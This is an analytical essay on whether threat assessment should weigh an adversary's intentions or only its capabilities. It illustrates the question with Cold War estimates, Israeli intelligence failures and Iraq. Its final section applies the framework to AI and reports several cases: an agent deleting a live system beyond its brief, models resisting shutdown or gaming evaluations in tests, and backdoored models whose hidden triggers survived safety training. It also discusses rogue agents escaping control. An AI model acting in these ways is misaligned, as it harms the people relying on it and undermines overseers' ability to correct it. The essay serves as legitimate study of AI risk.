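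The cut in manpower was weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe might have made the same offer. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, noted in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* that a shrinking pool of recruits was already making so large a force hard to maintain. It also asked whether the men to go would be combat troops or construction brigades. Gorbachev had a financial motive too. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, show that a month before the speech he told the Soviet leadership that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on military needs.

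Other parts of the offer were stronger evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, Gorbachev also promised to reduce assault landing troops, including assault-crossing units and their equipment, which looked to NATO like particularly offensive forces. Losing such units would hamper a government that was planning to attack far more than one that only meant to defend itself.

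Two weeks before the speech, American intelligence agencies had predicted that the Soviets would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts. They also said Moscow might reorganise its units to fight a long war with NATO more effectively and present this as a unilateral reduction. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser in the new Bush administration, later wrote that the speech had created an atmosphere of optimism "with a largely rhetorical flourish". He had some reason for scepticism, since in December the cuts were still only a promise. But an observer who expects a hostile state to do everything a friendly one would has in effect set the hostile pass rate at 99% for every test, so no test can change his mind. Yarhi-Milo argues that some leaders behave like this, keeping their suspicions unchanged after a concession that requires real sacrifice, when Bayes' rule implies they should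 lower them at least a little.

Even an observer of this kind had a reason to relax once the tanks had left. If the cuts reduced the loss from an attack, L, from 1,000 to 500, the probability of attack needed to justify laying the mines would rise from 1% to 2%, regardless of what anyone thought of Gorbachev's intentions.

### Expensive precautions and precautions that provoke

Most defence decisions involve things that cost more than a few mines. If the small country needs a standing army that costs 100 and would prevent half the loss, the threshold is 20%, so a 5% chance of hostility does not justify the army. In such cases, realists who plan on the possibility of conflict differ in practice from those Brooks called postclassical, who plan on its probability. The two groups would usually give the same advice about cheap precautions.

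A precaution may also make the neighbour more likely to attack. With p at 5%, the expected loss without mines is 50. Laying mines costs 5 and halves the expected loss from an attack at any given p. If the mines frighten the neighbour so much that p rises above 9%, the country is worse off for having laid them, even though they work as designed.

### Vast losses and worst cases

Realists reply that a state may not survive its mistake. In the formula this makes L very large and the threshold very low. If L is a billion, a precaution that costs 5 and prevents half the loss is worth taking at a probability of one in a hundred million. An argument of this form might justify almost anything if someone describes a bad enough disaster.

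It can be sensible to guard against a very unlikely danger, as people do when they insure their houses against fires that will almost certainly never happen. Insurers can estimate the chance of a fire from past records, but nobody can tell from experience whether the chance of an unprecedented attack is one in a million or one in a billion, and the most a country should pay for a precaution differs a thousandfold between the two. It is just as hard to know whether the precaution would prevent half of the loss or none of it. The precaution may also have a tiny chance of causing the disaster, for instance by setting off a war through a false alarm. A planner who counts the remote chance of an attack has to count this chance as well, and the two may roughly cancel out.

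Treating the loss as infinite makes the problem worse. Any precaution with any chance of helping would then be justified, whatever sacrifices it required, and the planner could not choose between one that prevents a tenth of the danger and one that prevents nine-tenths, because both would have infinite expected benefit.

Another way to deal with unknown probabilities is to ignore them and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is called the maximin rule. Without the mines, the small country's worst outcome is a loss of 1,000. With them it is 505, so maximin favours the mines. It would still favour them if they cost 499, because a loss of 999 is better than a loss of 1,000. In this example maximin gives the same answer as setting p to 100%. According to Yoder and Haynes, realists of Mearsheimer's school require something close to that when they tell states to act as if they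 were certain of others' hostility.

The problem is clearest when a country faces two dangers and can afford to guard against only one. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the neighbour invades and costs the country 1,000, and an even chance that raiders cost it 900. Guarding against either attack would halve the loss from that attack. If both attacks came, the country would lose 1,400 if it had guarded against the neighbour and 1,450 if it had guarded against the raiders, so maximin favours guarding against the neighbour. That would save 0.5 on average, while guarding against the raiders would save 225.

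Maximin also depends on which outcomes the planner includes. If the mines might provoke a war, and the country would lose 1,000 in that war even with the mines in place, then the worst-case loss from laying them is 1,005, and under maximin the planner should now leave the crossings alone. A hawk and a dove can both use maximin and reach opposite conclusions because they imagine different catastrophes.

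The rule is more reasonable when nobody can sensibly estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is intolerable, and avoiding it means giving up very little. But when a precaution requires so little sacrifice, almost any probability of hostility also justifies it under the ordinary threshold.

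## Which mistakes has each approach produced?

A government that relies on its reading of an adversary's intentions may be unprepared for an attack, while one that prepares for whatever the adversary could do may spend heavily to guard against an attack that nobody was planning. There are well-known historical examples of both, but in most of them the government misjudged both intentions and capabilities, and each mistake reinforced the other.

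### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather and knew a good deal about Egypt's plans for crossing the Suez Canal, but the day before the attack its head, Eli Zeira, still rated the probability of war as low. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, put much of the blame on a belief that Egypt would not start a war until it could strike Israeli airfields far behind the front, and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. Israelis came to call this belief "the conception". It came partly from secret reports of what Egyptian leaders thought, and it was roughly accurate until the autumn of 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He planned for his army to take a strip of land along the canal,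 under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles. He did not expect to drive Israel out of all of Sinai, but he hoped the shock of the attack would restart diplomacy.

In 1973, Israeli analysts were right that Egypt could not defeat Israel, but wrong to conclude that Egypt would not attack. They relied on the third of Abbot Smith's grounds for calling an action unlikely, that the country would lose more than it gained, but they misjudged what Sadat hoped to gain. Smith kept ruinous wars in his estimates even when he thought them improbable, and the 1973 war is a good reason to follow his practice.

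Analysts also had a harmless explanation for the build-up, since Egypt regularly held large exercises. In the spring of 1973, Israel had raised its readiness, at some expense, because an Egyptian attack seemed possible. Zeira had thought war unlikely then too, and no war came. By October he had a record of being right, and Egyptian troops on the canal had become much less alarming.

Israel could not have followed the capabilities rule strictly. Its small standing army was supposed to hold the borders until reservists arrived, and calling up the reservists took a large part of the workforce away from its jobs. The Egyptian army stood on the canal all year round, so a strict version of the rule would have required Israel to keep its reservists mobilised all year too. Mobilisation was so expensive that it made sense only with some evidence of hostile intention, so Israel had to judge what Egypt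 meant to do. Moving more tanks up to the canal in the first days of October would have been much cheaper, and the rule would have been good advice for that decision.

### Israel in 2023

Fifty years and a day later, Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into southern Israel. They and others who followed them killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army published the main findings of its inquiries in February 2025. It accepted that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians, and found that it had both misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated the group's capabilities.

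Israeli officers had believed that Hamas was deterred. They thought it preferred quiet, work permits and outside money to another large war, and they considered its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, a pragmatist. The army focused more on Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, which seemed more dangerous. It also expected intelligence to warn it of any large attack, so it kept few troops on the Gaza border.

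Over several years before the attack, Israeli military intelligence obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a mass assault across the border, but officers dismissed it as unrealistic. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that one version, a document of about 40 pages which Israel code-named "Jericho Wall", had circulated among officers for more than a year. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary.

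The officers who dismissed the plan misjudged Hamas's capability as well as its intentions. According to the inquiries, the army had assumed that Hamas could attack on the ground at no more than eight points along the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. A planner who ignored intentions and prepared for everything the army thought Hamas could do would still have prepared for at most eight breaches. Israel's deployment also contributed to Hamas's net capability, since a border with a few hundred soldiers is much easier to overrun than one on full alert.

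The belief that Hamas was deterred probably helped keep the estimate of its capability low, because an army that has decided an adversary doesn't want a war has less reason to study how that adversary would fight one. The New York Times reported that Israeli signals intelligence had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios in 2022 because it considered this a waste of effort.

These findings come from the army's own inquiries, which did not examine the government's decisions. In November 2025 a panel of senior reserve officers led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged some of the inquiries inadequate. But the army had little to gain from reporting that it had held the plan and had not believed it.

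### The bomber gap

American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s erred in the other direction. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the error in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. At an air show in July 1955, American attachés in Moscow counted 28 of the new long-range bombers that the West called Bisons. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had flown. It then calculated future production from the floor space of the Moscow factory, assuming that the factory worked two shifts, its workers would get faster with practice, and the Soviets would build a second factory. In 1956 American intelligence predicted that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

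Economists at the CIA found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently making Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force's calculation required batches of ten. In early 1960, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 135 heavy bombers in total.

According to Kaplan, the calculation depended on an assumption about Soviet intentions, even though it looks like a pure projection of capability. Air Force analysts believed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and they trusted the evidence that agreed with this number. If the factory was making only half as many aircraft as it could, perhaps the Soviet leaders did not want 500. Few people drew that conclusion, because in October 1957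 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and people could then believe that the Soviets had decided to build missiles instead.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Over the next four years many Americans came to believe that the Soviets had, or would soon have, far more of these missiles than the United States, a supposed lead known as the missile gap.

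The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers that later analysis found the Soviets had deployed. The first two rows cover missiles the Soviets could have ready, and the others cover launchers. Launchers matter more because a missile in a warehouse cannot be fired at short notice.

| Estimate | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957: possible missiles | 100 by mid-year at the latest | 500 possible | 500 by mid-year at the latest | – |
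| 1958: possible missiles | 100 | 500 | 500 at the latest | – |
| February 1960: expected launchers at mid-year | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960: Air Force dissent | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| September 1961: launchers | – | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 (mid-year) |
| September 1961: Air Force dissent | – | about 50 (mid-year) | about 100 | about 250 |
| Launchers actually deployed at mid-year | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

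The actual figures come from a history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, gives an even lower figure of two missiles deployed by the end of 1960. By either count, the estimate of early 1960 was far too high. For mid-1961, the agencies expected 35 to 50 times as many launchers as the Soviets had.

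#### Was the 500 a forecast?

In the original estimates, 500 missiles was the number the Soviets could have. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies estimated that the Soviets would probably have up to 10 prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They said the Soviets *could* probably build missiles and launch sites, and train crews, fast enough to have 100 missiles one year, and 500 two or at most three years, after the first 10.

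The same document also contained a judgment about intentions, which made the 500 look like a forecast. The agencies believed that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and in a footnote they arbitrarily defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. A reader would reasonably conclude that the Soviets were going to build 500 missiles as fast as they could.

The agencies were more careful the next year. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the State Department's published text of the 1958 estimate, explains in footnotes that the agencies had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 100 and 500 missiles to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate how many the Soviets would probably want or have. The CIA (1959) later explained that it had no evidence about Soviet intentions and needed some yardstick for how fast a force could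 grow.

These explanations spread less widely than the numbers. Politicians and journalists compared what the Soviets could build with what the United States planned to build, which Thielmann calls comparing apples and oranges. The United States could also have built more missiles than it planned to. A fair comparison would have used either both countries' capacities or both countries' probable programmes.

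#### The change of yardstick

In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier estimates had described a theoretical Soviet capability, while the new ones described what the Soviets would probably do. Senators suspected a trick. At a hearing on 29 January they questioned Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, for most of a day about why the basis of the estimates had changed. Dulles answered that the agencies also had more evidence than before.

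The new figures were still enormous. They should have been much closer to the truth, since the agencies no longer assumed that the Soviets would build everything they could. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* records that the agencies saw no sign of a crash programme. They inferred that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to deter an American attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. They based their forecast partly on how many missiles such a force would need, given the number of American bomber bases and missile sites.

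The agencies disagreed about how many launchers the Soviets would have. For mid-1961, army and navy intelligence expected about 140, at the bottom of the agreed range, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards the top. The Air Force dissented more sharply about later years. Its intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would therefore have 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later.

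The largest recorded error in a forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 came from a reading of intentions, although people often cite the missile gap to show the danger of planning on capabilities. The claim that the Soviets *could* have had 500 missiles by then may also have been wrong, but nobody can test it against the four launchers they had, because they did not try to build that many. The four launchers do refute the belief that the Soviets were in a hurry to deploy their first ICBM in large numbers.

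The agencies had also misjudged capability. Test flights showed that the Soviet rocket was powerful and reliable, and the agencies assumed it would be put into service. But the rocket was huge, needed elaborate launch sites served by railway, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. These limits made it a poor weapon, though it served the Soviet space programme well. In 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

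#### Who gained from high figures?

The Air Force gained most obviously from high estimates, because a large Soviet missile force was the best argument for a large American one. In Kaplan's account, officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower estimates. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate of August 1960 and thought the footnotes served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

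Manufacturers and politicians had their own reasons to favor high estimates of Soviet missile strength. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for the company that made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, who hoped to run for president, took Lanphier to see CIA director Allen Dulles. An interagency committee investigated and found nothing to support the claim. John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate in 1960, said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

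The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Americans to believe in the missiles, and he boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked at the time why he exaggerated, he answered that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. A weak state may have as good a reason to lie about its capabilities as a hostile state has to hide its intentions.

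But self-interest cannot explain the whole error. The CIA did not stand to gain from a larger missile program, yet its forecasts were also far too high. In August 1960 it favored an estimate of 400 launchers for mid-1963, more than four times the real number. The army and navy, whose interests lay in a low figure, favored 200, still more than double the real number. Thielmann himself thinks it is hard to reach firm conclusions about the motives of the Air Force or the Democrats.

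Another cause was the demand for a number. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 that appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that the evidence on Soviet production and deployment was so poor that the estimators would have preferred to give no figures. They gave figures because they considered the Soviet ICBM the one threat to which the United States had no answer, and because defence planners needed something to plan against.

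#### How satellites settled the matter

By 1960 there were good reasons to doubt the high figures. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 they had carried out only 15. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a programme of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on anything like that scale. The agencies admitted in their August 1960 estimate, excerpted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, that they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range.

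The Soviet Union was vast and closed to foreigners, and American spy planes had not photographed most of it. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a spy plane on its way to the suspected missile site at Plesetsk. According to the CIA history, the estimators refused to treat the lack of evidence of missiles as evidence that there were none, which was reasonable while they could see so little.

In August 1960 an American satellite of the Corona programme returned its first usable film, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy flights combined. The pictures were poor at first, but as they improved and analysts learned from the test range what a launch site looked like, the analysts could check suspected sites one by one. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the missile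 force barely existed. His report proved little by itself, because an agent can be mistaken or under enemy control, but the photographs taken that summer supported his claim.

In September, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs, the weapon Americans feared most and had been least able to observe, to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found three launch complexes, all still under construction, and had ruled out many previously suspected sites. Their estimate of medium-range missiles, which threatened Western Europe, held up well, as the new evidence supported a figure of 250 to 300 launchers.

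The Air Force still dissented, with an estimate of about 50 launchers. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. The Air Force was inferring capability from conduct, and it assumed that Khrushchev would not have dared to threaten the West without the missiles. But Khrushchev was bluffing, and a leader who is bluffing also behaves aggressively.

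### When the forecasts were too low

After the missile gap, many people assumed that American intelligence always exaggerated Soviet strength. Albert Wohlstetter disputed this in a 1974 *Foreign Policy* article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", which criticised low forecasts of Soviet strength. Sceptics were unlikely to listen to him. In the late 1950s he had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, and had warned in a famous article that American bombers might not survive a Soviet surprise attack. According to Kaplan, RAND's analysts were then receiving mainly the Air Force's figures. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 Soviet missiles.

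For his 1974 article, Wohlstetter compared dozens of forecasts that American defence secretaries had given since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviets later deployed. The forecasts of long-range missiles were usually too low, often even at the top of their range. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that nothing indicated the Soviets were trying to build a nuclear force as large as the American one. By the early 1970s the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, and the United States had 1,054.

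A judgment about intentions again distorted the estimate, this time making it too low. American officials believed that a much smaller force would satisfy the Soviets, as it had a few years earlier. An estimate based only on what Soviet industry could build would have been more accurate.

Wohlstetter's comparison also has limits. It begins after the 1961 correction, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. It covers only bombers and missile launchers, and in the same decade some American analysts exaggerated other Soviet programmes, such as a network of air-defence sites that they mistook for a defence against ballistic missiles. Still, he showed that analysts do not always overestimate, and that one famous mistake can push the next generation of analysts into the opposite one.

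#### Team B

Complaints like Wohlstetter's helped bring about an unusual experiment in 1976. The CIA, then under George H. W. Bush, gave outside experts access to its secret material and let them write rival assessments. The best-known panel of this "Team B", led by the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims.

Team B exaggerated Soviet capability, and critics usually remember it for that. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but a 1993 article by Anne Hessing Cahn put the real number at 235. Yet Pipes's panel had objected that official estimates paid too much attention to weapons that analysts could count and too little to what Soviet leaders wanted. The panel thought they wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and it interpreted ambiguous evidence in that light. When it found no sign that the Soviets had a new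 way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that they might have deployed one already.

A better account of Soviet doctrine would not have shown how many bombers a factory was producing. Team B's defenders can still point out that Soviet military writers discussed how to fight a nuclear war, and that official analysts sometimes assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The official estimates made between 1974 and 1986 also erred. A 1989 CIA review found that they had overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their long-range nuclear forces. Wohlstetter had criticised earlier forecasts as too low, but forecasts were becoming too high at about the time his criticism took effect.

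### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

The agencies made this mistake even though they were judging what Iraq had, as the capabilities rule advises. They had little direct evidence after United Nations inspectors left in 1998, so they relied on what they believed about Saddam Hussein. He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s. He evidently still wanted such weapons, so analysts supposed that he still had them.

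Once they believed this, they could read almost any evidence as support for it. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium, though specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no weapons, analysts took this as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. The presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons. It found that analysts had in effect begun to require proof that the weapons did not exist, instead of proof that they did.

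The analysts were partly right about Saddam's intentions. The Survey Group concluded that he hoped to resume some of his weapons programmes once international sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to stay unsure of what he had. But this partly correct reading led the analysts to the wrong answer about his capabilities. In terms of Singer's formula, they let a high score for intention raise the score for capability, then treated the second score as independent evidence of a threat.

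The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), doubted that better analysts would have concluded that Saddam had no weapons. Given Saddam's history, it was more plausible that he had weapons than that he had destroyed them and was still behaving as if he had something to hide. Jervis thought careful analysts could have said how little direct evidence they had and expressed much less certainty. That might have mattered, because a government considering war as a precaution can reasonably treat a suspicion differently from a near-certainty.

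### The attacks that never came

The two Israeli disasters count against one approach and the bomber and missile gaps against the other, while Iraq and Team B are in dispute. A tally would not show how often either approach fails, or which is more reliable, because these cases are not a random sample. They are famous because something went badly wrong.

Suppose that over several decades an intelligence service judges 1,000 times that a neighbour will not attack in the coming months, and is wrong five times. The five surprise attacks will lead to official inquiries, resignations and books, but nobody will write a book about the 995 correct judgments. A historian who reads the books will find that trusting the neighbour's intentions led to disaster every time, although it did so only once in 200 times. He would find the same five disasters if the service had made only 20 such judgments and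 been wrong in a quarter of them, so he cannot learn the error rate from the books.

Canada has left its long border with the United States almost undefended for generations, though its neighbour could overrun it. This policy relies on a judgment about American intentions that has so far been correct, and it has saved Canada a great deal of money. The case hardly ever appears in studies of threat assessment, and neither does Iceland's failure to prepare for a British conquest in peacetime.

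Precautions based on capability are just as hard to judge. If a country fortifies its border and nobody attacks, the fortifications may have prevented an invasion or wasted money. When Israel raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 and no war followed, that did not by itself show whether the alarm had been false or the response had deterred Egypt. The same uncertainty may apply to Hamas, which Israeli officers said in 2025 had come close to launching its attack on three earlier occasions and had held back for reasons they did not know.

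The two kinds of failure also come to light differently. When analysts wrongly judge that an adversary will not attack, the attack exposes the mistake at once, and with casualties. An exaggerated estimate of the adversary's strength may go unnoticed unless somebody later gets an accurate count, as the Americans did with satellites in 1961 and with inspectors on the ground in Iraq. Without such a count, the estimate goes uncorrected and still looks like a sensible precaution.

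## How has the rule been applied to AI?

Security analysts have begun to include AI systems among possible "threat actors", their term for anyone who might mount an attack. The term used to cover only people and organisations, such as states and criminal gangs. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how someone might tamper with a model so that it secretly serves them, lists "misaligned AI agents" alongside terrorist organisations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and the fear is that a misaligned one might interfere with its successor's training to pass on its own aims. The list covers only agents that are already misaligned, so it doesn't show how likely any particular agent is to be dangerous.

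In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew up what they believe is the first formal profile of a rogue AI system as a threat actor, using a method from computer security that describes attackers by their capabilities, infrastructure and victims. They profiled two kinds of agent. The first escapes from the computers it was meant to run on and acquires resources for itself. They thought this would take abilities that current systems had not fully shown. The second is an agent that an organisation installs on purpose but that then goes beyond its brief. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

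Nothing in that story suggests hostility. Bollinger and her co-authors call the AI system the threat actor only "to the extent the framing applies". In June 2026 they had no confirmed case of an AI system outside human control to check their profiles against.

### Intent times capability

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank with its origins among the scientists who built the first atomic bombs, has applied the old formula to AI in the most detail. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) came out in May, after workshops with more than 300 participants. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work, though FAS states that the views are the authors' own. FAS uses two formulas:

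Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat = Intent × Capability

The formula for threat is Singer's, but it omits his reminder that both factors are estimates. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat do damage, and FAS thinks it is often what defenders can change most directly. Vaccination, for example, made polio far less dangerous without eliminating the virus.

Like Singer's formula, these two would miss accidents if taken literally. FAS calls them heuristics and points out that the factors affect one another, since attackers adapt to defences. It also draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster even when nobody intends harm.

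#### AI in human hands

FAS sorts opinion about AI into three camps, which disagree about who the actor is. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped and that only humans matter as actors. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to electricity and studies the people and institutions that use it. The "autonomous power" camp thinks AI systems may become actors themselves.

FAS's discussion of threats is mostly about human actors with better tools. AI helps them work faster and on a larger scale, sift more data and tailor their attacks to individual victims. Criminals can automate fraud, and groups with modest skills can attempt cyber operations that once required a well-funded institution. In biology, AI makes information easier to get, although laboratory work is still a serious obstacle.

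In the river example, the invented intention scores were 0.9 for the raiders and 0.05 for the large neighbour. If an AI tool adds 0.1 to the capability of each, the raiders' threat score rises by 0.09 and the neighbour's by 0.005. The increase is eighteen times as large for the raiders because they already want to attack.

This is ordinary threat assessment, because the intentions being assessed are people's. But FAS thinks AI makes those intentions harder to read. A commander may choose an option because his software ranked it as urgent, and a foreign government may have to guess whether a machine's action reflects what its owner wanted.

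#### AI as an actor

FAS is more tentative about AI as a threat actor. It explains the idea through convergent instrumental goals. Systems with very different objectives might take similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because those steps help with almost any objective. Mearsheimer's argument that great powers seek dominance has much the same form.

Researchers have built test scenarios in which models resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation. FAS calls this evidence early and limited, and reports the main criticism that many of the scenarios were artificial or practically invited the bad behaviour. Such tests can show that a model is able to do something under special conditions, but not that it is likely to do it unprompted in ordinary use.

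FAS also writes that greater capability "does not automatically produce harmful intent". A more capable system can pursue its aims more effectively and for longer, so capability increases the harm a bad disposition can do but is not evidence of one. For military AI, FAS recommends studying the technology and also the incentives, institutions and operators around it. Someone who followed the capabilities rule strictly would leave out much of this context.

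### Dropping intent from the formula

One author took a stricter position in a 2026 essay on an online forum, arguing that analysts should assess the threat from AI by capability alone. The author says that threat assessment normally weighs capability against intent, but that this fails for AI because an AI system's intent is highly ambiguous, since it varies with context and may be hidden.

The essayist's main evidence for hidden intent is an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, the researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then to do harm. The models passed standard safety tests, and the harmful behaviour survived later safety training. This shows that safety training can fail to remove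 a hidden disposition, but the researchers deliberately trained it in, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often one arises by itself.

The essayist is also too quick to leave intentions out because they are ambiguous, since an uncertain intention can still matter when the precaution is expensive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) instead holds that tests of capability show what harm a system could do, but that judging how likely the harm is also requires an assessment of the system's propensities. Both kinds of test are still immature. One model gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. Measuring capability is therefore less reliable than the essayist's argument requires, and Grabo made the same complaint about counting enemy forces.

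The essayist has a better argument about costs. If the danger turns out to be small, the world will have spent a little on monitoring and evaluation bodies that are useful anyway, but if it is large, not having them could be catastrophic. This is the reasoning behind the mines at the river crossing, and it works for monitoring. But the essayist also wants governments to commit in advance to particular responses when AI reaches set levels of capability, and to use the supply of advanced chips as a means of control. Those measures could be very expensive for companies and countries that meant no harm. Low cost is a reason to adopt the estimating rule and do some planning, but the essayist also uses it to defend a triggering rule.

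### The argument in four premises

These writers between them supply the materials for a general argument, though none of them sets it out in full:

1. The AI system could do grave harm if it acted against the people who built it or use it.
2. Nobody can verify its aims.
3. Its aims may turn out to be different once the stakes are real, however well it behaves in tests.
4. The harm may be impossible to reverse.

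Therefore, people should prepare as if the system might be hostile.

**Objections to premise 1 (grave harm).** People in the mirage camp would reject this premise outright. Someone in the normal technology camp might accept that a system has an impressive gross capability but doubt its net capability against alert staff and well-protected computers. CNAS gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers. Such a model would be very hard to shut down, but whether it could copy itself depends on its hacking skill, its internet access and the defences around it. CNAS thought models had lacked the skill as recently as 2025 but were improving fast, so this objection has to be checked again for each new system.

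**Objections to premise 2 (unverifiable aims).** A test can change a probability without verifying anything, as the depot inspections did. How much tests of AI systems can change it is disputed. Another objection is that there may be no aims to verify. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses capability as its main measure because capability can be observed, much as the essayist does. But without a convincing theory of how the system works inside, the paper does not infer intent from text that evaluators label "deception". It examines only whether people can elicit, detect and reduce such output. So doubt about intent does not by itself lead to planning for the worst.

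**Objections to premise 3 (a change when the stakes are real).** Critics of the test scenarios say that AI systems might behave better when the stakes are real. CNAS itself noted in March 2026 that the misbehaviour researchers had seen so far was more severe in experiments than in actual use. It replied that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and limits what a developer can promise about more realistic scenarios.

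The best support for this premise is a case CNAS describes that involves no deception. An agent was trained to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, but nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved.

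**Objections to premise 4 (irreversible harm).** Most failures can be reversed. The deletion at Amazon's cloud business was bad, but it was over in 13 hours. CNAS makes the narrower claim that misalignment may be difficult or impossible to undo in computer hacking and AI research. If that is right, the argument covers only models with dangerous abilities in those areas and enough access to use them.

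Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion on their own. In the threshold p × r × L > C, the premises about grave and irreversible harm make the loss L large, and those about unverifiable and changeable aims give reasons why good test results may not reduce the probability p by much. But the premises do not provide a starting value for p, the cost of the precaution, or the share of the harm it would prevent. FAS reports that for people in the autonomous power camp, even a low or highly uncertain chance of extinction could make the risk a top priority. That may justify cheap precautions and a good deal of research, but it cannot justify every precaution, for the same reasons that a vast loss could not justify every defence against the neighbour.

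### Hostile, possibly hostile, or not shown to be safe

People who say that AI should be treated as a threat may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a system *is* hostile. This is a claim about its disposition, and supporting it takes evidence about that particular system beyond the fact that it is capable. None of these writers makes the claim about AI systems in general.

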